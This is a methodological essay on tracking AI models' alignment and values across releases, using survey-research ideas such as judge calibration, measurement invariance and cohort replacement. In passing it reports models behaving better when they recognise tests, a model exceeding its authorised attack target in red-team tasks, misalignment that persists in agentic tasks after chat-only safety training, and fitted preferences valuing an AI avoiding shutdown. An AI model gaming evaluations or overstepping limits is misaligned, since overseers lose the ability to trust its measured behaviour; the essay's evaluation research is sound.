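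Even a little reasoning removed most of the shift. In a separate run, the 75 percent version was 21 points less aligned with no reasoning and 5 points less aligned after 256 tokens of reasoning (a few sentences), which the software often cut off before the model had finished. Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots also seemed to remove some of the shift, though this result is less certain. Kaplan found no sign that the model reasoned its way to a harmful position and then concealed it. Reasoning may reduce the shift because the medical examples contained none, so the training mainly changed how the model answers directly. Nobody has tested this explanation, and the effect may differ in larger models.

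The experiment also shows how turning on reasoning can create an artificial trend break. The version trained on correct advice gave aligned answers 84 percent of the time without reasoning and 97 percent of the time with up to 4,096 tokens of reasoning. If reasoning were switched on between two rounds, the series would record a 12-point improvement even though the model's weights had not changed. The safest approach is to keep a separate series for each setting and to record how the software handles answers that hit the length limit. In Kaplan's main runs, the software discarded those answers and generated new ones, which probably hid some of the shift.

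### The task around the question

The order of questions in the GSS changed how happy Americans said they were. A model's answers can also depend on the task in which a question appears. Trhlik and colleagues tested this with questions about countries and also with fitted utilities. For the utilities, they used 50 outcomes, including deaths averted in seven world regions, sums of money, animals saved and an AI avoiding shutdown. Five models compared every pair of outcomes 20 times in each of the five contexts used for the country questions, one of which had no task.

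The overall ranking barely depended on the context, with an average rank correlation of 0.96, but 61 percent of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. The correlation is high because the list includes extremes such as nuclear war, which stay at the bottom regardless of how other outcomes shift. World events changed rank least, with significant differences in 7 percent of comparisons, compared with 24 percent for human lives and 34 percent for animals.

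Some of the reordering affects the results people worry about most. In the school essay, for six of the seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death in the region. It did so for two regions in the video script and for none in the other three contexts. A researcher who moved the questions from a neutral prompt to a school essay could mistakenly report that the model had begun to put AI above human life.

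Exchange rates differed by a median factor of 2.47 between the highest and lowest of five contexts, and by a typical factor of 1.55 between two contexts. Noise contributes to both figures, because even repeated fits of one unchanged context would give slightly different rates. For country rankings, Trhlik and colleagues measured the noise on one model, Llama 3.3 70B. Changing the context made a significant difference in 37 percent of comparisons, paraphrasing did so in 10 percent, and changing the temperature did so in 5 percent, the rate expected by chance alone.

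A prompt without a task is just another context, and there is no special reason to think it shows a model's real values. Measuring a trend requires keeping the context the same, but a trend in one context may not hold in another. Kaplan cites an experiment in which developers gave a model that had become misaligned further safety training on chat-style prompts. The model then looked aligned in chat tests but remained misaligned in tasks where it acted as an agent. A series based on chat questions would have shown a full recovery.

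### When the judge changes

Human coders can create a false trend when they sort open answers differently from their predecessors, as in the Detroit surveys. The same can happen with a judge model. Let p be the true share of aligned answers. Let s be the share of aligned answers that the judge labels correctly, and f the share of misaligned answers that it wrongly labels as aligned. Then

measured share = s·p + f·(1 − p)

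and if the same judge scores two releases,

measured change = (s − f) × (p₂ − p₁)

If the model hasn't changed, the judge's bias cancels and the measured change is zero, however bad the judge is. A real change still comes out too small, because s − f is less than 1 for any imperfect judge. Kaplan's judge for medical answers labelled all the correct ones as safe but caught only 77 percent of the harmful ones. When it labelled 54 percent of a model's answers harmful, the true figure was probably about 70 percent.

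Replacing the judge removes this protection. Suppose, with invented figures, that 90 percent of answers are aligned in both rounds. The old judge has s = 0.98 and f = 0.20, so it rates 90.2 percent of answers as aligned. The new judge is much better at catching misaligned answers but a little stricter with aligned ones, with s = 0.94 and f = 0.05, so it rates 85.1 percent as aligned. The series falls by five points, although the share of aligned answers has not changed and the new judge is, on the whole, better.

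*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) tested real changes of this kind. Replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as judge raised scores by 0.03 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Li's remedy is an anchor set, a collection of answers that people have already scored. The current judge rescores these answers at regular intervals. The answers and the human scores never change, so if the gap between the judge's scores and the human scores changes, the judge must have changed.

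Li's system checks the gap after every new score. An ordinary test at the 5 percent level, repeated that often, raised a false alarm in 75 percent of the data streams in which nothing had changed. Li instead treats each score as a bet that the gap has moved. The bettor starts with one unit, and each score multiplies the stake by a number above or below 1. If the judge is unchanged, these multipliers average 1, so the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 units is at most one in 20, however often someone checks.

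This method detected the switch to Gemini 3.5 Flash in all 60 runs and never attributed the change to the tested system. A stricter scoring prompt was harder to identify because it lowered the system's scores and could set off the alarm on those scores first. With a rule that waited up to 300 more items for a change to appear in the anchor scores, Li attributed the change correctly in 110 of 120 runs, and in all 240 runs on a second dataset. Researchers who test a model only when a new release appears can use a simpler method and rescore the whole anchor set before each round.

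Anchors can't show whether an unchanged judge treats a new release differently from an old one. The cancellation requires s and f to be the same for both, and they may not be if the style of the answers changes. In AI Watchman, Dai and colleagues had this problem with a much simpler scorer, a list of phrases such as "I can't repeat". GPT-5 often offers a summary or an edited version instead of openly refusing. They had to write an almost entirely new list for it, and they left these indirect refusals out of the count. The measured refusal rate was 3.9 percent for GPT-4.1 and 1.2 percent for GPT-5, and some of that fall may come from refusals the list could not recognise.

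A judge can also favour certain models. *Section 4b*, which summarises part of Anthropic's system card (a developer's report on a model's abilities and safety tests) for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a test of whether Claude models give higher ratings to transcripts labelled as Claude's. Haiku 4.5 showed measurable favouritism, while Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview showed a bias of less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. If researchers told the judge who wrote each answer, switching the judge from Haiku to Opus could lower Claude's scores while other companies' stayed level. To catch this, people need to score a sample of answers from every new release and compare their scores with the judge's.

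### When models notice the test

Models increasingly recognise that they are being tested. If a model behaves better when it does, its scores can improve without any change in how it treats ordinary users. Let a be the share of test questions that the model recognises. Then

measured misbehaviour = a × (rate when it notices) + (1 − a) × (rate when it doesn't)

Suppose a model misbehaves in 2 percent of the tests it recognises as tests and 20 percent of the others. If one release recognises a fifth of the tests, its measured rate of misbehaviour is 16.4 percent. If the next recognises 70 percent, the rate falls to 7.4 percent. Misbehaviour seems to have more than halved, though the rates for recognised and unrecognised tests have not changed.

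Models have increasingly recognised when they are being tested. Nolan (2025) reported in *‘I think you’re testing me’* that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often did so. A year later, this issue affected a large improvement between two releases. OpenAI gave its models difficult or impossible tasks to see whether they would go beyond the target they were authorised to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 percent of cases without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none.

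According to the news site Transformer, GPT-6 Astra also mentioned much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol that it was being evaluated. Forkast reports that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found signs of this in 41.1 percent of samples at high reasoning effort. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence either way. OpenAI added in the change log of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, and that readers should consider it alongside the findings on evaluation awareness.

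The fall from 48 percent to zero may still be mostly real. Recognition alone could explain it only if GPT-6 Astra recognised practically every test and behaved perfectly each time. But the figures can't show how much of the improvement would remain in ordinary use.

GPT-6.2 Astra is a less obvious case. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the new models score about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026; quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of knowing that it was being evaluated. If recognising a test improves behaviour, the flat score would mean that GPT-6.2 Astra behaves worse than GPT-6 Astra in situations it doesn't recognise as tests. If recognition has no effect, the flat score means that behaviour stayed about the same.

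Evidence on the size of the effect is mixed. Kaplan cites one study in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. In Kaplan's own experiment, answers to the questions that looked most like tests shifted no less than answers to the others, so there was no sign that recognizing a test was hiding a change. This is weak reassurance because there were few natural-looking questions for comparison. Two judges rated the questions 6 out of 7 on average for resemblance to a test.

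How often a model mentions being tested is an unstable measure of how often it recognises a test. GPT-6 Astra writes down less of its reasoning than earlier models, Transformer notes, so it may recognise more tests than it mentions. The count also depends on which words researchers search for. Kaplan's first list also picked up sentences in which the model was only "evaluating" its options. Researchers therefore shouldn't use the rate of mentions to correct the scores. They can instead include questions drawn from real use in every round and check whether scores on those follow the same trend as scores on the obvious tests.

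### Kaplan's calibrated instrument

Kaplan treats a set of test questions like a laboratory scale, which technicians check against itself and against known weights before they trust it. The first check is a *null test*, in which researchers measure an unchanged model twice. The true difference is zero, so any difference they find is noise.

Kaplan did this with 40 combinations of model and settings. On the questions about resources and access, the two readings typically differed by about 3 percentage points, but the differences went in both directions and averaged only 0.6 points. The 95 percent confidence interval wrongly excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, which matches the expected rate of 5 percent. This happened in 1 of 40 cases on questions about accepting human oversight and in none on harmful requests.

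A test that finds no change in an unchanged model could be insensitive, so it also has to detect real changes. To check this, Kaplan trained versions of the model on the same 6,000 medical questions and varied only how many of the answers were harmful. With reasoning off, the readings fell steadily as the share of harmful answers rose, but with reasoning on, the first detectable shift came when that share reached 90 percent.

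Kaplan compared the versions trained on harmful content with one trained on correct advice, because fine-tuning has effects of its own. With reasoning off, training on correct advice alone lowered Qwen's refusal rate on harmful requests by 31 percentage points from the original model's. If Kaplan had used the original model as the baseline, this side effect would have looked like a result of the harmful content.

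Kaplan then broke down the remaining noise by source. The judge scored 600 replies a second time and gave the same label in 98.5 percent of cases. Across the main comparisons, the judge accounted for 2 to 16 percent of the variability and the models' own randomness for 73 to 96 percent. The rest came from real differences in how much individual questions shifted. Even where the judge's share was largest, a perfectly consistent judge would reduce the standard error by only about 8 percent, whereas doubling the number of questions would reduce it by 29 percent. This calculation covers only the judge's inconsistency, because scoring replies twice can't reveal a mistake the judge makes both times.

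The final step is to state the smallest shift the instrument would detect four times out of five, which is 2.8 standard errors. The table gives this shift in percentage points for three comparisons in which Kaplan found little or no change.

| | Declining extra resources | Accepting oversight | Refusing harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on: 75% harmful against correct advice | 3.2 | 5.7 | 14.7 |
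| Qwen, reasoning off: 25% harmful against correct advice | 8.0 | 8.7 | 21.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B: correct advice against original model | 10.8 | 11.3 | 19.6 |

The first two columns are each based on 30 questions with six paraphrases, and the third on 35 single questions. Precision improves with the square root of the number of questions, so halving the smallest detectable shift requires four times as many questions. To detect a 5-point shift in the Llama comparison, Kaplan would need 30 × (10.8/5)², or about 140 questions.

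When a test finds nothing, Kaplan reports how large a shift the test could have missed. With reasoning on, the 75 percent version was within 3 points of the version trained on correct advice. With reasoning off, the same two sets of weights were 30 points apart, so the limit applies only to the setting tested. An overall score can also hide a shift. In a preliminary run on seven kinds of behaviour, the combined score fell by 2.6 points, within the noise, while the score for declining extra resources fell by about 18 points.

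The method needs some changes before it can support a series of releases. Kaplan's two readings of a model were taken close together, so they don't capture differences that build up over months, such as new server software. Researchers can detect these by remeasuring one old release, preferably an open model, in every round. If its score moves by more than the null test allows, something in the instrument has changed. Outsiders also can't give a commercial model known doses of harmful training unless the company lets them fine-tune it. They can calibrate on open models, but questions that detect a 5-point shift in a small open model may be less sensitive on a commercial one, particularly if nearly all of the commercial model's answers are already aligned.

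## Whether the same answer means the same thing in different respondents

Questions that Kaplan calibrated on an open model may work differently on a commercial one, even if researchers send the same text. Survey researchers have this problem when they compare countries. Two people with the same view may choose different points on a scale because they understand the question differently or one of them avoids extreme answers. An instrument has *measurement invariance* if it relates to the underlying trait in the same way in every group or at every date.

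### How a trait produces an answer

Tests of invariance usually start from a model of one respondent's answer to one item:

x = τ + λξ + ε

The answer is x, and ξ is the trait behind it, such as sympathy for immigrants, which nobody can observe directly. The loading λ is how much the answer changes when the trait rises by one unit. The intercept τ is the expected answer when the trait is zero, and ε is random error. A computer estimates the loadings and intercepts from how answers to several items vary together.

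Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues (2023), in *Measurement invariance in the social sciences*, describe three main levels of invariance, each stricter than the one before.

| Level | What must be the same in every group | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items reflect the trait | Nothing yet |
| Metric | The loadings λ as well | How the trait relates to other things, such as age |
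| Scalar | The intercepts τ as well | Average levels of the trait |

To test for metric or scalar invariance, analysts force the loadings or intercepts to be equal across groups and check whether the model fits the data much worse. They commonly accept the restriction if the comparative fit index, which has a maximum of 1, falls by no more than about 0.01.

Suppose two countries have the same average sympathy for immigrants, ξ = 5. Surveys in both ask people to rate three statements from 0 to 10, and every loading is 0.8. In the second country, the translation of the last statement uses "allowed to come" instead of "encouraged to come". People there agree with it more readily, so its intercept is 3 instead of 1.

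| Immigrants should be | First country | Second country |
|---|---|---|
| welcome | 1 + 0.8 × 5 = 5 | 1 + 0.8 × 5 = 5 |
| given support on arrival | 1 + 0.8 × 5 = 5 | 1 + 0.8 × 5 = 5 |
| encouraged (or allowed) to come | 1 + 0.8 × 5 = 5 | 3 + 0.8 × 5 = 7 |
| Average | 5.0 | 5.7 |

The second country looks more sympathetic than the first, although sympathy is the same in both. The same error can also hide a real difference. If sympathy in the second country were only about 4.2, both averages would be 5.0.

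When the loadings are equal, the gap between two groups on an item is

difference in average answers = (τ₂ − τ₁) + λ(ξ₂ − ξ₁)

An observed difference between groups has two parts, an effect of measurement and the true difference. *Analyzing Observed Composite Differences Across Groups* reports a simulation in which unequal intercepts substantially distorted comparisons of total scores, while unequal loadings had only small effects.

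A test can catch the bad translation because one item behaves differently from the other two. If all three intercepts had been two points higher, the data would look the same as if sympathy had risen by 2.5 units, and the items would pass the test for scalar invariance. A general habit of agreeing with statements can therefore go undetected unless some items express the opposite view.

### The dispute over the World Values Survey indices

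The best-known argument about invariance concerns the index of emancipative values, which the political scientist Christian Welzel developed from Inglehart's work on the WVS. It averages twelve items in four groups of three:

- autonomy: whether children should learn independence and imagination rather than obedience
- choice: how acceptable people find divorce, abortion and homosexuality
- equality: whether men should come before women in education, jobs and politics
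- voice: how much priority people give to free speech and to having a say in government, at work and in their communities

Alemán and Woods (2016) tested this index and related ones on WVS data from 1981 to 2014. They concluded that the values were mostly not comparable between countries, "except among a small number of Western post-industrial societies". However, their test of emancipative values used eleven of the twelve items and covered only four of Welzel's ten cultural zones, three of them represented by a single country each.

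Sokolov (2018), in *The Index of Emancipative Values*, extended the test to all ten zones and found that the index failed even at the configural level. In every zone, at least one item had a weak, negative or statistically insignificant loading. Rudnev (2016), in *Is measurement invariance just a nonsense?*, describes a similar attempt in which the computer could not fit the models at all. Only the choice items passed Sokolov's tests, and they did so under a newer method that lets loadings and intercepts differ slightly between countries.

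Welzel and Inglehart replied in *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence* (2016) that these tests apply the wrong standard because the index describes societies, not individuals. Random errors in people's answers average out across a national sample, so the items can clearly vary together across countries even if they hardly do within one.

Sokolov answers that an error shared by a whole country does not average out. Suppose people in two countries like something equally and should average 3.5 on a scale from 1 to 4. If people in one country prefer extreme answers and people in the other avoid them, the averages will approach 4 and 3, and the gap will approach a third of the scale no matter how many people take part. Such habits affect many items at once, so they can also inflate correlations between countries' scores. The effect was modest in the one case where Sokolov could measure it.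 Correcting the choice scores for measurement error weakened their correlation with willingness to fight for one's country from −0.50 to −0.44.

Welzel and Inglehart also say that the twelve items define emancipative values and need not reflect a single underlying trait, just as a decathlon score adds up ten events whether or not good runners are also good throwers. Methodologists call such an index *formative*, and call one that measures an underlying trait *reflective*. Sokolov points out that if a future wave left out one of the four components, researchers could probably estimate a country's score from the other three, which suggests that all four reflect something in common. Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2023), in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, find the theoretical case for a formative index insufficient. Even if the index is formative, its parts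 have to be comparable, just as decathlon scores from two stadiums are comparable only if the tracks are the same length.

In a later article, *Non-invariance?* (2023), Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues attribute much of the failure to arithmetic. If half of a country's respondents say yes to each of two yes-or-no items, the answers can correlate perfectly. If 5 percent say yes to one and 50 percent to the other, the correlation can't exceed 0.23, even if everyone who says yes to the first also says yes to the second. Loadings depend on these correlations, so they can differ between a country where almost everyone rejects abortion and one where opinion is divided, even if people in both understand the question the same way.

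Meuleman and colleagues object that factor models exist for answers in ordered categories, and Sokolov had already used one. In a rejoinder, *Against the Mainstream*, Welzel and two co-authors maintain that the failures are an artefact of differing averages on closed scales. Their argument makes a failed test weaker evidence that people understand the items differently, but it gives no evidence that people understand them the same way, so comparability remains unproven.

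Welzel and his colleagues judge their value indices mainly by how well they correlate with outside facts. The indices explain 60 to 80 percent of the variation in dozens of indicators of development, cultural history and institutional performance across about 100 countries. Meuleman and colleagues respond that this test already assumes that countries' scores are comparable. A second commentary, *Evidence of Validity Does not Rule out Systematic Bias*, adds that an index can show all the expected correlations and still be biased.

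Sokolov's data show what a strong link can hide. These are the correlations of the index and its parts with a measure of effective democracy in 58 countries:

| | Correlation with effective democracy |
|---|---|
| Whole index | 0.83 |
| Choice | 0.81 |
| Equality | 0.73 |
| Voice | 0.58 |
| Autonomy | 0.57 |

Voice no longer predicted democracy once the analysis included either choice or equality. Choice and equality together explained 66 percent of the variation in democracy, compared with 68.5 percent for the whole index. The index's strong link with democracy is therefore little reason to think that voice and autonomy belong in it.

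The critics have the stronger case about exact scores and close rankings, which a shared national habit could easily change. The broad pattern in Welzel's data is harder to dismiss, and Sokolov does not claim that findings based on the index are completely wrong. Robitzsch and Lüdtke (2023) go further in *Why full, partial, or approximate measurement invariance are not a prerequisite*, arguing that researchers don't need invariance to compare groups. Part of the disagreement is about how to interpret a score. Researchers can observe that two countries' average answers to twelve fixed questions differ, but to call this a difference in emancipative values, they need evidence that the questions measure those values in both countries.

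### Comparing countries and comparing years

The dispute is mostly about differences between countries, whereas a trend compares one country with itself. If an item's loading and intercept stay the same in that country, the intercept cancels out:

change in average answer = λ(ξ₂ − ξ₁)

Swedes and Egyptians could therefore interpret an item differently while the trend in each country remained valid. Researchers would still need equal loadings to compare the sizes of the two trends. If the loading were 0.8 in one country and 0.4 in the other, the same change in values would look twice as large in the first.

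Intercepts can also change within a country. When inflation fell in the 1980s, fewer Europeans had reason to choose "fighting rising prices", whatever their values. Leitgöb and colleagues note that invariance often fails when researchers compare many periods or periods far apart. Researchers therefore need to test a national trend separately, and a failure of invariance between countries doesn't settle whether that trend is valid.

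When judging whether answers are comparable, researchers should treat releases of an AI model more like different countries in a survey than like successive rounds of it. Training can change how a model uses a rating scale as well as what it appears to value, so researchers can't assume that item intercepts are the same across releases. If the intercepts differ, two releases with the same underlying values can give different ratings.

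### Human questionnaires and language models

In *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) compare giving a model a human personality test to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm, where the monitor may show a number even though the robot has no pulse. They argue that a model's score can't be read as a measure of a human trait unless the test items relate to that trait in models as they do in people.

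Much of the evidence comes from personality tests, because psychologists know how human answers to them are structured. A Big Five questionnaire measures five broad traits, such as extraversion, with several items for each. In human data, the items for one trait vary together and form a block. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) reviews attempts to find the same blocks in language models' answers. Dorner and colleagues (2023) did not find them in three language models. Cronbach's alpha, a common measure of how consistently items vary together, was sometimes acceptable even where the five-trait structure fitted very badly. Wang and colleagues (2025) also failed to recover the five traits.

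The three models in the 2023 study also showed *agreement bias*, meaning they tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite. The bias reached 1.5 scale points. Questionnaires usually include reversed items, such as "I am quiet" for extraversion, to cancel out this bias. But reversed items can make a model that ignores the questions look normal. Suppose a model answers 4 to everything on a scale from 1 to 5. If half the items are reversed, its answers to those items count as 2 and its average is 3.0, which is within the range of averages for the five traits (2.89 to 3.66) in one human sample that Sühr and colleagues cite.

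This habit can also produce conflicting trends. If the next release answers 5 to everything, its score on the balanced questionnaire stays at 3.0, while its score on one without reversed items rises from 4 to 5. Averaging the reversed and unreversed items separately would reveal the problem.

*Social desirability bias* is the tendency to give answers that make the respondent look good. Contreras cites Salecha and colleagues (2024), who found that models' personality scores moved towards the desirable end by up to 1.2 standard deviations as they answered more items. The effect was larger in more capable models and seemed to begin when a model detected that it was being evaluated. Newer models are generally more capable, so this bias could make successive releases look steadily more agreeable and less anxious. Sending each item in a separate request should reduce the bias, although a single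 item may still be recognisable as part of a test.

### One component behind 45 questionnaires

Even if human questionnaires don't measure human traits in models, the models' answers may have a structure of their own. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) looked for this structure by giving 50 models 45 questionnaires on subjects such as personality, values, empathy and well-being. Each request contained one item with its answer scale. They reduced each questionnaire to a single score per model and then used principal component analysis, which finds the combination of scores that captures the most variation between models.

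One component captured 47.1 percent of the variation, and the next largest captured 12.0 percent. The main component correlated, positively or negatively, at more than 0.5 with 32 of the 45 questionnaire scores, and at more than 0.9 with those for empathy, mindfulness and difficulty in regulating emotions.

Plisiecki and colleagues call it the "Pinocchio dimension" because it seems to partly reflect how readily a model claims to have inner experiences. Models at one end agree more than models at the other with statements about feelings and bodily sensations, and less with flattering statements about themselves.

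Two further tests support this reading. In the first, the researchers asked the models to answer as a typical human, so that they could describe feelings without claiming to have them. Disagreement between models shrank on many items, including some about mental imagery, inner speech and empathy. A score calculated from the models' original answers to the items where disagreement shrank correlated at 0.86 with the component. In the second, three psychology interns who did not know the hypothesis rated the content of 300 items. Items about inner life tended to correlate positively with the component, and socially desirable items negatively, after controlling for the other properties the interns rated.

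All six rated properties together explain only 22.1 percent of the variation in how strongly items relate to the component. The 47.1 percent applies to the 45 summary scores, each built from the main pattern in the models' answers to that questionnaire, and not to the conventional trait scores or to all the individual answers. Without a human sample for comparison, the figure can't show that models vary in fewer ways than people do.

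Researchers tracking these scores could still mistake movement along this component for many separate changes. GPT-5.4 scored 1.42 on it and GPT-5.4-Pro scored −10.34, a gap of almost two-thirds of the range across the 50 models. If these were successive releases, researchers might report changes in empathy, mindfulness and emotional control. The simpler explanation would be that one model is less willing to say it has feelings.

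### Whether conduct backs up the answers

Welzel's reply to the critics suggests another way to validate models' answers, by testing whether the scores predict what models do. The scores might predict this even if the items don't vary together as expected.

Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, tested this on eight open models. They ranked ten basic values within each model using two versions of a questionnaire. They then ranked the values again using real requests for advice or opinions, measuring how likely the model was to produce each of five prewritten replies that expressed different values. The two questionnaires gave similar rankings, with an average correlation of 0.74, but their correlations with the ranking from the replies were only 0.31 and 0.28.

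The human participants did tend to say that a reply resembled their own thinking when its values matched their questionnaire profile. For models, part of the problem may be that the questionnaire's wording makes its purpose obvious. When Song and colleagues rewrote the items to disguise what they measured, models answered items about the same value less consistently.

The problem could still lie in the human concepts, so Contreras wrote 300 items about things chatbots actually do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unnecessary disclaimers. Twenty-five models each answered every item 30 times. The answers formed five reliable factors, which Contreras compared with ratings of how the same models replied to ordinary prompts.

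| | Self-report and human ratings | AI judges and human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Average correlation | 0.09 | 0.51 |

People and AI judges broadly agreed about how the models behaved, but the models' descriptions of themselves did not match either set of ratings well. Noise in the human ratings would limit even a perfect self-report to correlations of 0.55 to 0.78, so noise can't explain why the average correlation was only 0.09. With only 25 models, the individual correlations are imprecise, and the one for verbosity could be from −0.18 to 0.70.

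The study also shows how an outside check can mislead. Models' reports of their own responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with the AI judges' ratings, but at only 0.18 with people's ratings of the same kind of behaviour. A researcher who used only AI judges would have concluded that the self-reports were valid. Welzel's critics raised a similar objection, that a score and its outside criterion can share a bias. Contreras treats the result as suggestive, since chance could explain it.

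The evidence that fitted preferences predict a model's conduct varies with the kind of conduct. Zhou and Ackerman told models that if their essay, grant abstract, incident report or translation won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. Blind judges preferred work done for an outcome the model ranked high over work done for one it ranked low in 51.2 percent of cases, which is consistent with chance. The test could detect differences in effort, since urging the models to do their best produced the better piece 76.8 percent of the time. Work for generally harmful causes won only 40.5 percent of the time against work with no cause attached.

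The fitted utilities may still help predict other behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman cite Slama and colleagues (2026), who found that preferences predicted the models' advice on donations and some of their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. Calling the preferences meaningless would therefore go too far, though they seem to predict what a model will recommend better than how hard it will work.

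The correlations in Song's and Contreras's studies describe models at one date, so they can't show whether answers and behaviour change together. If each model had its own constant bias in describing itself, self-reports might rank different models incorrectly but still track changes within one line of releases. To check this, researchers would need to measure both answers and behaviour over several releases and compare the changes.

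### When only some items are comparable

Full invariance is rare even in human surveys. Leitgöb and colleagues describe a weaker standard, *partial invariance*, under which averages may be comparable if two items have equal loadings and intercepts across groups, even if the other items differ. Some studies found this insufficient, but more recent simulations support it under a range of conditions.

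The usual tests of invariance need many respondents in each group, and repeated answers from one release don't count as separate respondents. Contreras, for example, weighted the repeated answers so that each model counted as one respondent. Researchers could test invariance between 50 models from one year and 50 from another. With only two releases, they can only look at how each item changed and make an assumption about which items to trust.

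Suppose all loadings are 1, and agreement with four items changes by +0.5, +0.5, 0 and 0 points. The trait could have risen by 0.5 while the last two intercepts fell by 0.5, or the trait could have stayed the same while the first two intercepts rose by 0.5. The answers fit both explanations equally well. Some statistical methods assume that most items are invariant, but that doesn't help when the items split evenly.

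Researchers can deal with this by calculating the result for every plausible pair of trusted items. If the four changes were +0.5, +0.5, +0.4 and −0.1, the average of a pair would range from 0.15 to 0.5. The researchers could then report a rise without claiming to know its size, provided at least two of the items are invariant. They would also need reversed items to rule out a general increase in agreement. Ratings of behaviour in the situations the items describe could help them decide which items to trust.

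*GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) placed 20 models on Inglehart and Welzel's two cultural axes by asking them to choose between two defensible courses of action. The study varied the model's assigned role and the topic for all 20 models, and the language and temperature for 11 of them. Scores moved by more than 20 percent of the scale, but the models stayed in broadly the same order. Researchers tracking values could therefore conclude that a new release is further along an axis than the old one if both answered under the same conditions, even when scores can't be compared across conditions.

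That conclusion applies only to the kind of question asked. Didenko and colleagues cite the STONIC study, in which models' answers to a values questionnaire had a median rank correlation of only 0.04 with the values expressed in their free-text responses to situations. A tracker with no evidence that any items are comparable can still report that one release agreed with a particular statement more often than another did. It should publish the statement and the two percentages without claiming that a particular value has changed.

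## Who is being surveyed when each release is a new model

Even if a question measures the same thing in every release, researchers still have to decide whose values the trend describes. The GSS describes American adults, but most of those who were adults when it began in 1972 have since died, so its trends reflect both people changing their minds and younger people replacing older ones. Survey researchers can separate these two effects, and their method helps show what a trend across AI releases consists of.

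### Replacing people and changing minds

A *cohort* is a group of people born in the same years. If w is a cohort's share of the adult population and p is the share of its members who agree with a statement, the change between two surveys is

total change = Σ (w₂ − w₁) × average p + Σ average w × (p₂ − p₁)

where Σ adds up all the cohorts and each average is over the two dates. The first sum is the effect of cohort replacement, and the second is the effect of change within cohorts. Here are two cohorts with invented figures:

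| | Share of adults, 1980 | Agree, 1980 | Share of adults, 2010 | Agree, 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Born before 1950 | 70% | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Born in 1950 or later | 30% | 50% | 70% | 60% |
| All adults | 100% | 36% | 100% | 54% |

Replacement contributes −0.4 × 35 + 0.4 × 55 = 8 points, and change within cohorts contributes 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 10 = 10 points. Agreement would have risen from 36 to 44 percent even if nobody had changed their mind. Real analyses use narrower cohorts, because some of the younger group in 2010 were still children in 1980.

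The two parts can also go in opposite directions. In *A Generation of Attitude Trends Among U.S. Householders*, Davis (2011) compared 43 GSS attitudes in the mid-1970s and in 2006–2008. Cohort replacement and rising education made the country more liberal, while the other influences of the period made it slightly more conservative.

*America's Liberal Social Climate and Trends* (Hout, 2022) applied a related method to 283 GSS variables from 1972 to 2018. For each variable, Hout compared how much birth cohort and survey year each explained beyond the other. Cohort explained more for 195 variables (69 percent). The most recent cohorts were more liberal than the earliest on 60 percent of variables and more conservative on 5 percent. Within cohorts, 48 percent of variables moved in a liberal direction and 11 percent in a conservative one.

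Americans' attitudes to sex before marriage changed almost entirely because younger cohorts replaced older ones. In the early 1970s, 62 percent of those born before 1915 thought it was always wrong, while 51 percent of those born in 1954 thought it was not wrong at all, and neither cohort changed much afterwards. By contrast, much of the rise in support for legal marijuana, from 17 percent in 1987 to 67 percent in 2018, took place within cohorts. *Opinions on hard-to-discuss topics change more via cohort replacement* bases the claim in its title on data from several countries, though most of the opinions it covers hardly changed.

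Change within a cohort still mixes the effects of ageing with those of changing times. Age equals the survey year minus the birth year, so a regression can't separate the effects of all three. Hout looked for signs of ageing in how cohort differences varied from year to year, and found significant ones for 25 of the 283 variables, such as being retired or spending an evening in a bar.

A repeated cross-section also can't show which members of a cohort changed. A panel can, but Smith and Stephenson, in *An Analysis of Test/Retest Experiments*, point out that asking the same people twice measures both real change and errors in the answers. In the GSS panel, people's political views correlated at only 0.62 with their views two years earlier. Presumably some had moved left or right, and others had just picked a neighbouring point on the seven-point scale.

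### Cohorts, one ageing respondent, or neither

A release is like a cohort in that it enters the population on a certain date, shaped by its training text and by what developers taught it at the time. But a release with fixed weights does not change as people do. If the provider changes nothing else, the second sum in the formula is zero, and any trend in the answers users receive comes from replacement. Replacement is also much faster than in a human population, since a provider can retire a release and move all its users to the next one in a day.

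Some researchers describe a series of releases more like one person growing up. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) traces the GPT family from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5 in 2025 and finds that the family's values converge into an increasingly compact core, a process it calls crystallization. The pattern may be real, but GPT-2 and GPT-5 are different models, not one person whose opinions settled with age. The pattern reflects changes in OpenAI's methods and data, and OpenAI could reverse it in the next release.

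If a line of releases behaved like one respondent, each release should be a good guide to the next. *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* (2026) tested this on three successive Llama models of the same size by checking how well they reproduced results from human surveys. The two older releases got the sign of the human result right in 13 of 14 test pairs, and the newest did so in 10. With only 14 pairs, the drop could be due to chance, but none of the three measures improved steadily across the releases.

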